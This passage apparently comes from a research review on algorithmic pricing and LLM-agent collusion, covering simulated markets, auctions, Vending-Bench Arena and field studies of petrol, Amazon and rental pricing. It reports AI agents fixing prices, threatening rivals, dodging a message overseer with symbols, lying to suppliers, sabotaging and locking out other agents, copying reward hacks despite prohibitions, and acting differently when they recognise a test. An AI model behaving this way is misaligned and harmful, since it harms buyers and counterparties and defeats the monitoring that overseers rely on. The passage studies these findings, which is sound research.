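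Whether collusion appears to weaken also depends on how it is measured. Keppo and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, and replacing one with a short-sighted agent lowered the average to 2.00. The paper classifies this as weaker collusion, and shoppers did pay less. But 2.31 is so far above the joint-monopoly price that two sellers charging it would each earn only 0.239, compared with 0.333 at 2.00. The profit-based collusion index therefore rises from 0.14 to 0.96.

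The studies also used different stopping rules. Keppo and colleagues ended a run once prices had stayed close together for 100 periods. Lee chose not to stop runs early, because some markets in a pilot had changed course later, more often with some models than with others. Some prices in the first table might have moved again if the runs had continued.

### Telling agents not to collude

If a few words in a prompt can raise prices, a few more might lower them. Three groups tried this, with very different results.

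Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added a notice to each agent's prompt that prohibited coordinating output with competitors, restricting output to raise prices, and specialising in some products while leaving others to a rival. The notice also warned that the agents' decisions might be monitored. They ran 90 sessions with the notice and 90 without it. Severe market division occurred in 44 percent of sessions with the notice and 50 percent without it, and the average score was only slightly lower with the notice, at 3.02 compared with 3.10. Grok-4 Fast's score improved from 3.20 to 2.40 with the notice, but GPT-5 Mini's worsened from 2.93 to 3.60.

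In the pricing experiment of Keppo and colleagues, GPT-5-mini agents charged much less when they were told to avoid collusion but not told how. Two patient agents charged 2.31 without the instruction and 1.04 with it, barely more than the cost of a unit. At the lower price each seller earns about 0.022, a tenth of the competitive profit, so a firm would have a strong reason to delete the instruction. Keppo and colleagues note that a regulator might not be able to check whether the firm had kept it.

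Since both studies tested GPT-5 mini, the difference probably comes from the tasks and the wording. An agent that sets one price can obey by lowering it, but an agent that allocates production has no equally obvious way to obey. The notice in the production experiment also told the agent to choose the quantities that maximised its own profit. Concentrating on the product it can make cheaply looks like a way to do that, even though the notice forbids specialising.

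Garra tried a milder warning with DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the headphone market, telling them that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might respond to sustained high prices. With the profit wording from Fish and colleagues, the average price fell from 1.73 to 1.58, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive level. With the undercutting wording, the average price rose from 1.40 to 1.45, still just below the competitive level.

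### Changing the rewards or the competitors

Other attempts changed what the agents earned or whom they competed against. The results are easier to compare side by side:

| Attempt | Source | What it measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prohibition | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Sessions with severe market division | 50% | 44% |
| Monitoring and fines | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Sessions with severe market division | 50% | 6% |
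| Instruction to avoid collusion | Keppo and colleagues | Average price, two patient agents | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| Warning about a regulator | Garra | Average price, profit wording | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| Hidden penalty | Garra | Average price, profit wording | 1.73 | 1.51 |
| Third seller with random prices | Garra | Average price, profit wording | 1.73 | 1.33 |

In the enforcement scheme of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a program outside the agents checks the quantities each round for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. A flagged firm first gets a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profit for the round, and as a last resort a suspension. Firms can recover their standing by changing what they produce. The scheme is designed to make the expected fine at least as large as the gain from colluding. In Lin's market, dividing the market completely raises a firm's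 profit by 356 a round, and a 35 percent fine on a profit of 1,800 comes to 630, so division no longer pays if the firm expects a fine in more than about 57 percent of rounds. With a 100 percent fine, that threshold falls to about 20 percent.

The average score fell from 3.10 to 1.82, and fell for all six combinations of models. The researchers had chosen the size of the fines in earlier trials and fixed it before these sessions. Enforcement resulted in 427 fines over 90 sessions, and only nine sessions had no warning or penalty.

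How much buyers gained is less clear, because the scheme fined firms for specialising and the score mainly measures how much they specialised. Each round's notice also advised the agents to "diversify across commodities", which the written prohibition did not, so clearer instructions, rather than the fines, may explain some of the improvement. The score also counts the allocation of 80 and 5 units as severe collusion, although it leaves buyers better off than competition does. Firms could also satisfy the program by making equal amounts of both products but too little of each. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to exploit such fixed thresholds.

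Garra targeted overcharging by subtracting a penalty from the profit shown to each agent, without telling the agents about it. The penalty grew with how far above the competitive price a seller charged, how much it sold and how long the overcharging lasted. If both sellers kept charging the joint-monopoly price, the penalty would eventually reduce each one's profit from 0.337 to about 0.174, less than the competitive 0.223. At a price of 1.65, each would still keep about 0.269, so moderate overcharging would have earned more than competitive pricing. The agents nevertheless settled at 1.51, and three of the seven runs ended above the competitive price. The agents' notes gave no clear sign that they had guessed there was a penalty.

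A real regulator would find this penalty hard to copy because the formula uses the exact competitive and joint-monopoly prices. If the regulator estimated those prices wrongly, it could fine sellers for competing.

Garra's third approach added a seller that picked its price at random between 1.43 and 1.52. This lowered the competitive price for the two agents to 1.39, but they charged less than that, 1.33 on average, and all seven runs ended below the competitive level. Garra cautions that ordinary competition from another seller explains part of the fall, and that seven runs with a single model are only exploratory. In the three-seller market of Keppo and colleagues, by contrast, the third seller was another copy of the same patient agent, and the price rose to the joint-monopoly level.

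## Agents that can talk, trade and run businesses

The agents described so far could only set a price, a quantity or a bid. An agent that runs a business can also email its competitors, bargain with suppliers and read public listings. This gives it more ways to collude, including by explicit agreement.

### A private channel and a public board

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game that the company ran with three to eight agents. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic ran the game without direct channels, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny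 by reading a public listings board.

Anthropic calls both results collusion, but the evidence for the second is weak. If the products were interchangeable, competing sellers would also charge the same price, close to the wholesale cost of 10. Telling collusion from competition therefore requires knowing the price the agents converged on, which Anthropic doesn't give. The post also omits the model, the full instructions, the number of runs and the competitive price. Fish and colleagues provide much better evidence that agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages.

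### Messages between sellers in an auction

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) gives the numbers that Anthropic's post lacks. Five buyers and five sellers, all language-model agents, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In every round, buyers submitted bids and sellers submitted asking prices, and the market paired the highest bids with the lowest asks. If a bid was at least as high as the ask, the pair traded at the midpoint between the two. Each agent could trade one lot per round, so at most 150 lots could change hands.

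In the basic version, sellers ran on GPT-4.1 and could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The prompt asked for maximum profit and did not suggest colluding. Agrawal and colleagues then changed the conditions:

- They removed the message channel.
- They added a message from the chief executive, which threatened to decommission the agent if it did not maintain healthy profit margins.
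- They added an overseer agent that scored the sellers' messages for collusion. Sellers knew about it and knew they could lose their trading licence. After a top score, every message had to fit in five characters.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' combined profit | Approximate lots traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
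| Messages and threat from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and threat | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The last column divides the combined profit by the average profit per lot, so it is only a rough estimate.

Sellers that could send messages asked for higher prices, and their asks became more alike over time. Their written reasoning also showed more signs of coordination. But they earned less in total, apparently because the buyers refused many of their offers. Unlike in the headphone market, where a formula determines how many shoppers buy, these buyers could hold out for a better price. The difference in profit could also be due to chance, since there were only ten sessions with messages and ten without.

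Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the sellers' cost and the buyers' valuation. But five sellers and five buyers are willing to trade at any price between $80 and $100, so supply equals demand across that whole range. A price of $96 could therefore result from hard bargaining as easily as from collusion. This ambiguity matters most for the chief executive's threat, which raised the price by about $6. The researchers acknowledge that a seller threatened with shutdown has its own reason to refuse low bids, regardless of what other sellers do.

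The overseer lowered the average price by about $4, but it made almost no difference when the chief executive was also threatening the sellers. Monitoring the messages also changed how sellers wrote. Some tried to get around the five-character limit by sending symbols, such as an arrow pointing down. One planned to sound out its rivals "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* reports a similar experiment with eight-round auctions and an optional message channel. Every model tested used the channel to negotiate minimum prices, although nothing in the prompt suggested it.

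### Competing vending machines

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, orders stock and sets prices, and its score is the money it has at the end. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. Their instructions are to make as much money as possible.

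Andon Labs has run the Arena with successive generations of models, and their behaviour has varied considerably:

| Month in 2026 | Competing models | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 took part, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and GPT-5.5 never did |
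| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | The models agreed on a minimum price, and all three broke agreements |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

The models often recognised that they were colluding. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Opus 4.8 considered whether a rival could report it for collusion. It noted that the simulation had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour but no stated rule against coordinating prices. It then agreed to a rival's proposal and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34 percent. Opus 4.8 also frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they charged less than the agreed price, openly stating a threat that Q-learning programs had to discover by trial and error. When it declined to collude, it usually cited the risk of a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics.

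Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was unethical and illegal "even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which explains only part of the difference.

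Messaging makes it easy for agents to agree on a price, but they still have an incentive to undercut it, and agreements did not always last. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of the July games, in which all three models bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it charged $2.14. Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest machine, so a seller earns about 22 cents per customer if all three share the market equally at $2.15, but 64 cents if it takes every customer at $2.14. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3.

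The September models behaved differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four September games, so a model could do well without colluding.

Newer models may avoid collusion because they recognise the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Andon Labs' finding that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that it was in Vending-Bench and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested the same model in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. Its cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent when the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agents'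 behaviour.

This is a weaker explanation for Opus 5.5, because all three September models continued to deceive their suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. A model that was behaving well because it thought it was being tested would presumably have avoided that too. Awareness of a simulation can also make behaviour worse, since Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 sometimes justified misconduct on the grounds that no real person would suffer.

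### From prices to other group outcomes

The pricing experiments suggest that agents with different owners can settle into a pattern no owner asked for, even when each agent follows a reasonable instruction. The agents interact repeatedly, can see what the others do, and tend to reason in similar ways because they run on similar models. Each agent's best choice also depends on what the others do. In a market, the resulting pattern may be a high price. If this is right, unintended patterns should also appear in settings without prices.

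Anthropic tested agents with conflicting instructions. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none initially knew about the others. In 120 four-hour runs per model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own programs. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, although sometimes only after one agent had locked out the rest.

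Nobody had told these agents to fight, but a truce could also produce an outcome that their users hadn't chosen. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers gave up the task that their users had assigned. The agent working in Rust had looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads among agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to pass that test and to report a task they couldn't complete. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them on the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna.

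Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, and 94 percent of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Labeling the cheat unacceptable reduced cheating but did not stop it. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

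Vaid proposes two explanations that could both be true. The label "accepted" may work as permission, and the teammate's code shows a method that passes when every honest solution fails. Colluding sellers have a shared interest, but under either explanation an agent can copy a cheat without sharing an interest with the agent that invented it or expecting anything from it.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents that could each see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But when the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. A warning from an honest teammate sharply reduced cheating if it came before the system had accepted the cheat, but when it came afterwards, 82 percent of agents still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all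 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

In one simulation from *Worse Together*, between 4 and 16 researchers needed to run jobs on a shared computing budget too small for all of them. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, while a team with one agent per researcher achieved 30 percent, even though its members could send messages. None of the paper's simulations involve cheating or an agreement. In the largest groups, many agents did nothing. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in groups of 4 to 10 percent in groups of 16.

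Giving agents more ways to communicate doesn't reliably fix such problems. In a simulated clinic where agents competed for appointments, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages, perhaps because they could already read shared patient notes. In simulated group bookings, one user's agent usually sent the others an important request, such as ordering only a side dish, but the agent that placed the order had that request in view only 47 to 67 percent of the time. When researchers reran failed bookings with Opus 5, 46 percent succeeded without any changes, and 73 percent succeeded when the ordering agent couldn't check out until it had read its messages.

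### Where the comparison with pricing breaks down

These cases support the claim that groups of agents can produce outcomes nobody intended, but they are a poor basis for predicting that agents will collude. Collusion is unusually easy in pricing because all the sellers gain from a high price, they can see whether the others are charging it, and the models' training data probably included economics textbooks that discuss the problem. Agents sharing a computing budget have no such obvious strategy to coordinate on.

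Some of the experiments also reward misconduct. Vending-Bench scores a model only on money, and the chief executive in the auction experiment threatened to shut down sellers with low margins. A real company would care about fines, its reputation and keeping its suppliers. But extreme demands for profit can't explain all the results. Vaid's instructions expressly prohibited the cheat, and the agents in Anthropic's conflict had ordinary programming tasks.

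Similar agents also often fail to cooperate even when they would all gain from it. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of game as the two-price market. The agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. In another experiment, agents competing to get jobs through a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

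In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents received a routing tip and a warning that others might follow it. The agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, whereas in stable tacit collusion a seller that changes its price alone loses money in the long run. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not settle on one road.

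Small differences between agents can help in such cases. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) had groups of nine agents choose where to send their requests, and each group could complete at most eight jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average from 6.00 to 7.25 completed jobs for the model Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 for Gemini. When all nine agents received the same number, the averages were 5.12 for Sol and 5.50 for Gemini. The different numbers didn't help Haiku agents, which all chose the same resource in every condition.

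Similarity makes agents' choices more alike, but not necessarily better for the group. Similar agents may find it easier to cooperate when everyone gains by doing the same thing, as when sellers all charge a high price. Similarity is a handicap when agents need to spread out, as drivers do when choosing routes. In a prisoner's dilemma, similar agents can all cooperate or all defect. Predicting the outcome requires knowing what the agents gain from making the same choice and which choice their model tends to make first.

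### Testing one agent at a time

Developers often test a model by itself, but several of these outcomes appear only when it can see or respond to other agents:

| Test | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problem with a faulty test (gpt-5.6-luna) | 7% cheated | 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat |
| Shared computing budget (Claude Opus 5) | 64% of the best possible result | 30% |
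| Decision that depends on scattered facts (Claude models) | Close to 100% correct with all the facts | 85% for Mythos 5, between 17% and 36% for the others |
| Vending machine (Claude Opus 5) | No rival with which to fix prices | Cartels in all six games |

The third row comes from another Anthropic experiment, in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favored the wrong option, and each agent also knew something the others didn't. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly, so the groups failed because the agents didn't share the decisive facts or didn't give them enough weight.

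Testing a pricing agent alone also doesn't show whether it will undercut rivals, punish them or propose a deal. A lone seller's agent is doing its job when it finds the most profitable price, but the same skill can lead it to a joint-monopoly price when it faces a rival. Solo runs of Vending-Bench can show whether a model lies to suppliers, but not whether it would join a cartel.

The results of a group test also depend on which rivals are chosen. In the June Arena games, Opus 4.8 joined cartels that Fable 5 proposed but never started one. If GPT-5.5 had been its only rival, those games might have had no cartels, and Opus 4.8 would have looked harmless. A result for one version of a model may also not hold for the next. GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor.

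Testing many combinations takes a lot of computation. *Worse Together* estimates that running 74 of its scenarios once with teams of Opus 5 agents requires about 3.4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Vaid's method takes less, because it can test a single agent by giving it a prepared record of another agent's cheating. A similar pricing test could show an agent a prepared email proposing a cartel. Such a test covers only behaviour that the researchers thought to prepare, and it can't show whether the agent would have sent that email itself.

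## Prices in real markets after algorithms arrive

Researchers studying a real market usually see only the prices, not the sellers' costs or the pricing programs, both of which they can examine in a simulation. They often have to work out which sellers use pricing software at all.

The European Commission reported in 2017 that most retailers tracked competitors' online prices, and that two thirds of those retailers used software to adjust their own prices. But researchers can rarely show that this software learns. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* describes retail pricing software as coded rules, which often run once an hour or once a day. Some rules stay fixed, while people or machine-learning methods adjust others over time.

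### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known field study. Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government unit, which passes the prices on to apps and car navigation systems. Regulators introduced the rule partly because they worried about tacit collusion. The rule gave the researchers the prices of every station in the country from 2016 to 2018, and it also gives each station's software its rivals' exact prices.

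According to trade publications, AI-powered pricing software became widely available to German gas stations in 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023) report its developers as saying that the software trains on past prices, sales, costs and market conditions and keeps updating as new results come in, and that most customers let it run without human intervention. The developers reveal little else about how it works, and there is no public list of the stations that bought it.

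Assad and colleagues therefore inferred adoption from four habits that such software should change:

- how many times a day the station changes its price
- how quickly it responds to a competitor's price change
- how strongly it responds to the price of crude oil
- how strongly it responds to local weather

For each station, the researchers found the week in which each of four habits changed most sharply. If at least two of those weeks fell within a month of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017. This clustering matters because every station has a week of sharpest change, whether or not it bought software, and unrelated changes would have been scattered over the whole period. The share of adopters depends on the habits chosen. A 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues used three habits and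 counted about 30 percent of stations as adopters.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. A station with an unusually good manager, or one in a growing town, might be more likely to buy the software and might also have raised its margin without it. The researchers therefore needed what economists call an instrument, something that made adoption more likely but had no other connection to a station's circumstances. They chose the decisions of brand headquarters, such as Aral's and Shell's, because headquarters had subsidised earlier technology, including electronic payment, and might well have helped stations adopt pricing software too. These decisions weren't public, so the researchers used a proxy, the share of a brand's stations that appeared to have adopted the software.

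This works only if headquarters changed nothing else that affected margins at the same time. A brand that changed its pricing policy centrally in 2017, without any AI, could have altered several habits at many of its stations at once. The method would then misclassify the new policy as software adoption. The 2021 draft also used local broadband quality as an alternative instrument, because the software runs online, and found similar but somewhat larger results.

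The researchers measured margins, the difference between the retail and the wholesale price:

| Stations compared | Effect on margins |
|---|---|
| All stations that adopted | About 15% higher |
| Adopters with no local rival | No increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, where only some adopted | No increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, where all adopted | Between 30% and almost 40% higher |

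Sources differ on the last figure. Clark and Ershov's summary of the accepted paper gives almost 40 percent. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the announcement of a talk Ershov gave after publication, gives 30 percent. Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) gives almost a third. In the draft, a 9 percent rise in the margin amounted to 0.8 cents a litre, so the usual margin was about 9 cents. An increase of 30 to 40 percent would therefore add roughly €1.30 to €1.80 to the cost of a 50-litre tank.

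The contrast between these markets is the strongest evidence that the software weakened competition. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations with no rivals and stations that were the only adopters in their area. The contrast is also evidence against a difference in repricing speed as the cause. In the headphone example, both sellers earned more when one could reprice quickly and the other couldn't, but German margins didn't rise when only some of the local stations adopted.

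Learned punishment would fit the pattern better. Once all the stations in a market had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, though not more likely to follow a rival's price increase. Clark and Ershov reasonably compare this to punishment or price matching. But such a cut may just be the most profitable short-term reply, and its speed could simply mean that the software checks prices more often. Stations that bought the same product might also have received similar recommendations, and nobody outside the industry knows which stations those were.

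The timing is also ambiguous. In the 2021 draft, margins started to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted the software, and Frick describes the process as taking a couple of years. A fixed rule should have had its effect almost at once, so the delay suggests learning. But Frick also notes that human sellers in another study of petrol prices took about as long to learn to collude, so the learners in Germany could have been managers who gradually worked out how to configure the software.

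The programs in the simulations would have needed far longer. German stations changed their prices about once an hour, or 8,760 times a year, so the million periods that Q-learning may need would take 114 years. Frick tested a more modern method, soft actor-critic, in the same kind of market with two sellers. It uses neural networks, so one experience also changes its estimates for similar prices, whereas Q-learning corrects one table entry at a time. Soft actor-critic could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years at one period an hour. In 36 percent of the tests, the rival's punishment made undercutting unprofitable. Even this method learns too slowly to explain the German rise, unless the software had learned a lot from historical data before it started setting prices.

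### Online shops

Sellers on Amazon often use repricing software, which automatically changes their prices when a rival's price changes. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2025) found that sellers who started using the software cut their prices by 17 percent, and that market prices fell by 10 percent. Judged by these figures alone, the software appears to benefit shoppers.

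The companies that make the software didn't want their customers stuck in price wars, so they developed "resetting" strategies. These regularly raise a seller's price to encourage rivals to raise theirs. Suppose two sellers' programs each undercut the other by a cent, but never go below $10. They soon reach $10 and stay there. If one program then resets its price to $15, the other's rule makes it charge $14.99. The programs start undercutting each other again, but both sellers earn more per sale until the price returns to $10.

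Musolff found that resetting gets competitors to raise their prices. In Musolff's model of sellers who choose among such strategies, prices fall at first but later rise a great deal, and the average price reaches the monopoly level when certain pairs of programs compete. A study that covered only the first months after adoption could therefore miss most of the long-run effect.

These price cycles resemble those in Klein's simulations, but Klein's programs learned them by trial and error, whereas people at the software companies designed the resets to raise prices. Musolff's evidence therefore shows that simple software can raise prices without an agreement between sellers, but it isn't evidence that software discovers such strategies by itself. The rival in the example only needs to undercut, and its owner may have bought the program to compete harder.

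Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked prices at online retailers that sell allergy drugs. Some retailers could change their prices every hour and others only about once a week, and some of the faster ones responded automatically to rivals. The faster retailers generally charged less for the same products. The faster seller in the headphone example also charged less, but its price was still above the competitive one, so a low price from a fast retailer isn't necessarily a sign of stronger competition. Brown and MacKay observed how the retailers behaved, but they used a model to conclude that the technology raises prices.

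*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) finds that pricing algorithms can make products cheaper. It combines simulations with data from Amazon, where sellers set prices and bid for advertising. When shoppers find it hard to search, sellers depend heavily on advertisements. Learning programs can then settle on low advertising bids, as the bidders in Banchio and Skrzypacz did, and the lower costs can bring prices below the competitive level. When shoppers compare many products, prices rise above that level. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* reports that Amazon shoppers typically look at just 15 products. Berman gives toothpaste as a product for which advertising matters more, and electronics as one that people compare more carefully.

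The Amazon data fit this prediction but can't confirm that learning programs were responsible. According to Zhao's slides on the study, the researchers didn't observe which sellers used algorithms, but inferred it from how closely prices moved together. Prices can also move together because sellers share a supplier or because their owners watch each other.

### Rental software in the United States

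Software also recommends rents for millions of American flats. The largest supplier, RealPage, has faced lawsuits over its software since 2022. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates that landlords use a RealPage algorithm to price nearly one in four rental units in multifamily buildings. Property managers can reject the recommended rents, but they reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of them.

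In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected adoption dates for pricing algorithms from archived conference surveys, press releases and social media. They combined these with yearly rents and occupancy rates from 2005 to 2019, by which time the sample had grown to 37,216 buildings. Two products with similar market shares, RealPage's YieldStar and its competitor LRO, dominated the market until December 2017, when RealPage bought LRO.

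Calder-Wang and Kim ask whether the software helps each landlord respond to demand, or sets rents as if its users were a single landlord. The two possibilities predict different things:

| | Compared with other landlords in a recession | Compared with other landlords in a boom | As more local landlords use the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response to demand | Lower rent, fuller buildings | Higher rent, emptier buildings | Users' rent and occupancy move in the same direction |
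| Coordination | Higher rent, emptier buildings | Higher rent, emptier buildings | Users' rent rises and occupancy falls |

The study found clear evidence that the software helped landlords respond to demand. From 2008 to 2010, during and just after the financial crisis, landlords who used it charged lower rents than similar buildings nearby and had fewer empty flats. During the recovery, from 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more empty flats. The software therefore lowered rents for some tenants when the economy was weak, and a ban would have prevented those reductions.

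Calder-Wang and Kim also found signs of coordination. In neighbourhoods where more landlords used the same product, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. The number of neighbours using the other product made no statistically significant difference. But rising local costs could produce the same pattern, so they built a model of how tenants in ten cities choose where to live and used it to test whether landlords were coordinating.

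The headphone market illustrates that test. Suppose an observer knows the demand formula but not the cost of a unit, and sees both sellers charging 1.93. If the sellers are competing, the formula p − c = μ/(1 − q) implies a cost of 1.53. If they are maximising joint profit, p − c = μ/(1 − 2q) implies a cost of 1.00. The observer can't tell from one observation which is right. Now suppose people become more content with their old headphones, so the appeal of buying nothing rises from 0 to 0.25, and both prices fall to 1.75. The joint-profit formula still implies a cost of 1.00, but the competitive formula now implies 1.38. This change in demand shouldn't affect the cost of making headphones, so the joint-profit formula is the better explanation.

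Calder-Wang and Kim's test also favours the explanation whose implied costs are unrelated to factors that shouldn't affect them. For the period before the takeover, it favoured joint profit maximisation among YieldStar's users and, separately, among LRO's users, with no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination raised rents by an average of $25 a month per unit in 2019. For the 4.2 million units priced with the software, that comes to about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives about $1.5 billion.

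Whether $25 is surprisingly little depends on how much landlords could gain from coordinating. An article in PYMNTS uses work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol to argue that fixed capacity keeps this gain small. When most flats are full, a landlord has little room for tenants leaving a more expensive building nearby. Nearby buildings then compete less for tenants, so coordination has less competition to remove.

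If RealPage's software coordinates rents, the takeover should have raised them most where the two groups of users it combined had been of similar size. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect on rents or occupancy. But RealPage says that it kept the two products and their databases separate, and LRO still had about 1.5 million units in 2023, as many as in 2017. With so little integration, rents might not have changed even if the software does coordinate them.

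The records also list only the company that managed each building in 2019, so some buildings may be counted as users of the algorithm before they adopted it. Yearly rents can't show whether rivals retaliated the week after a landlord cut its rent. Calder-Wang and Kim stress that they don't detect any act of coordination, only markups that look like those of landlords maximising their joint profit.

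The exact method of RealPage's software isn't public, but the company says it uses pooled, anonymised rent data to estimate how sensitive demand is to price. The rents it recommends would depend on whose demand it estimates. A single landlord's tenants can move to the building next door, so they are quite sensitive to that landlord's rent. The tenants of all RealPage's customers have fewer alternatives outside the group, so software that used their combined sensitivity would recommend higher rents. This could happen without anyone writing an instruction to collude.

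Landlords who share data may also charge different rents without coordinating, because each has better information with which to maximise its own profit. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, and their draft proposes a way to separate this effect from collusion. The comparison of joint and individual profit doesn't separate the two directly.

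### AI pricing across the economy

*The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies the whole US economy instead of one market. No direct records show which firms use AI to set prices, so the paper counts a firm as an adopter if it has posted an online job advertisement that requires AI skills and mentions pricing. A 2024 version of the paper reports that the share of pricing jobs requiring AI skills had grown more than tenfold since 2010.

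A January 2026 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City links these advertisements to company accounts. When the AI share of a firm's pricing jobs rose by one percentage point, its sales grew by more than 1 percent over the period studied, its employment by nearly 3 percent and its markup by 0.3 percent. If markup means price divided by cost, the price of a product that costs $10 to make and sells for $12 would rise by about 4 cents.

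Higher markups at firms that adopted AI pricing are weak evidence of collusion. Larger firms are more likely to adopt AI pricing, and a firm that is already growing may hire more specialists of every kind, including for AI pricing. A higher markup could also come from charging different customers different prices. Colluding sellers usually raise prices by selling less, whereas these firms were expanding. The San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* reports that prices respond more to changes in monetary policy in sectors with more AI pricing, which also doesn't require collusion.

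Job advertisements also miss firms that buy pricing software instead of hiring people to build it. German petrol stations and American property managers, for which the evidence of weaker competition is strongest, could hand their pricing to a vendor without advertising any AI jobs.

### What field data cannot show

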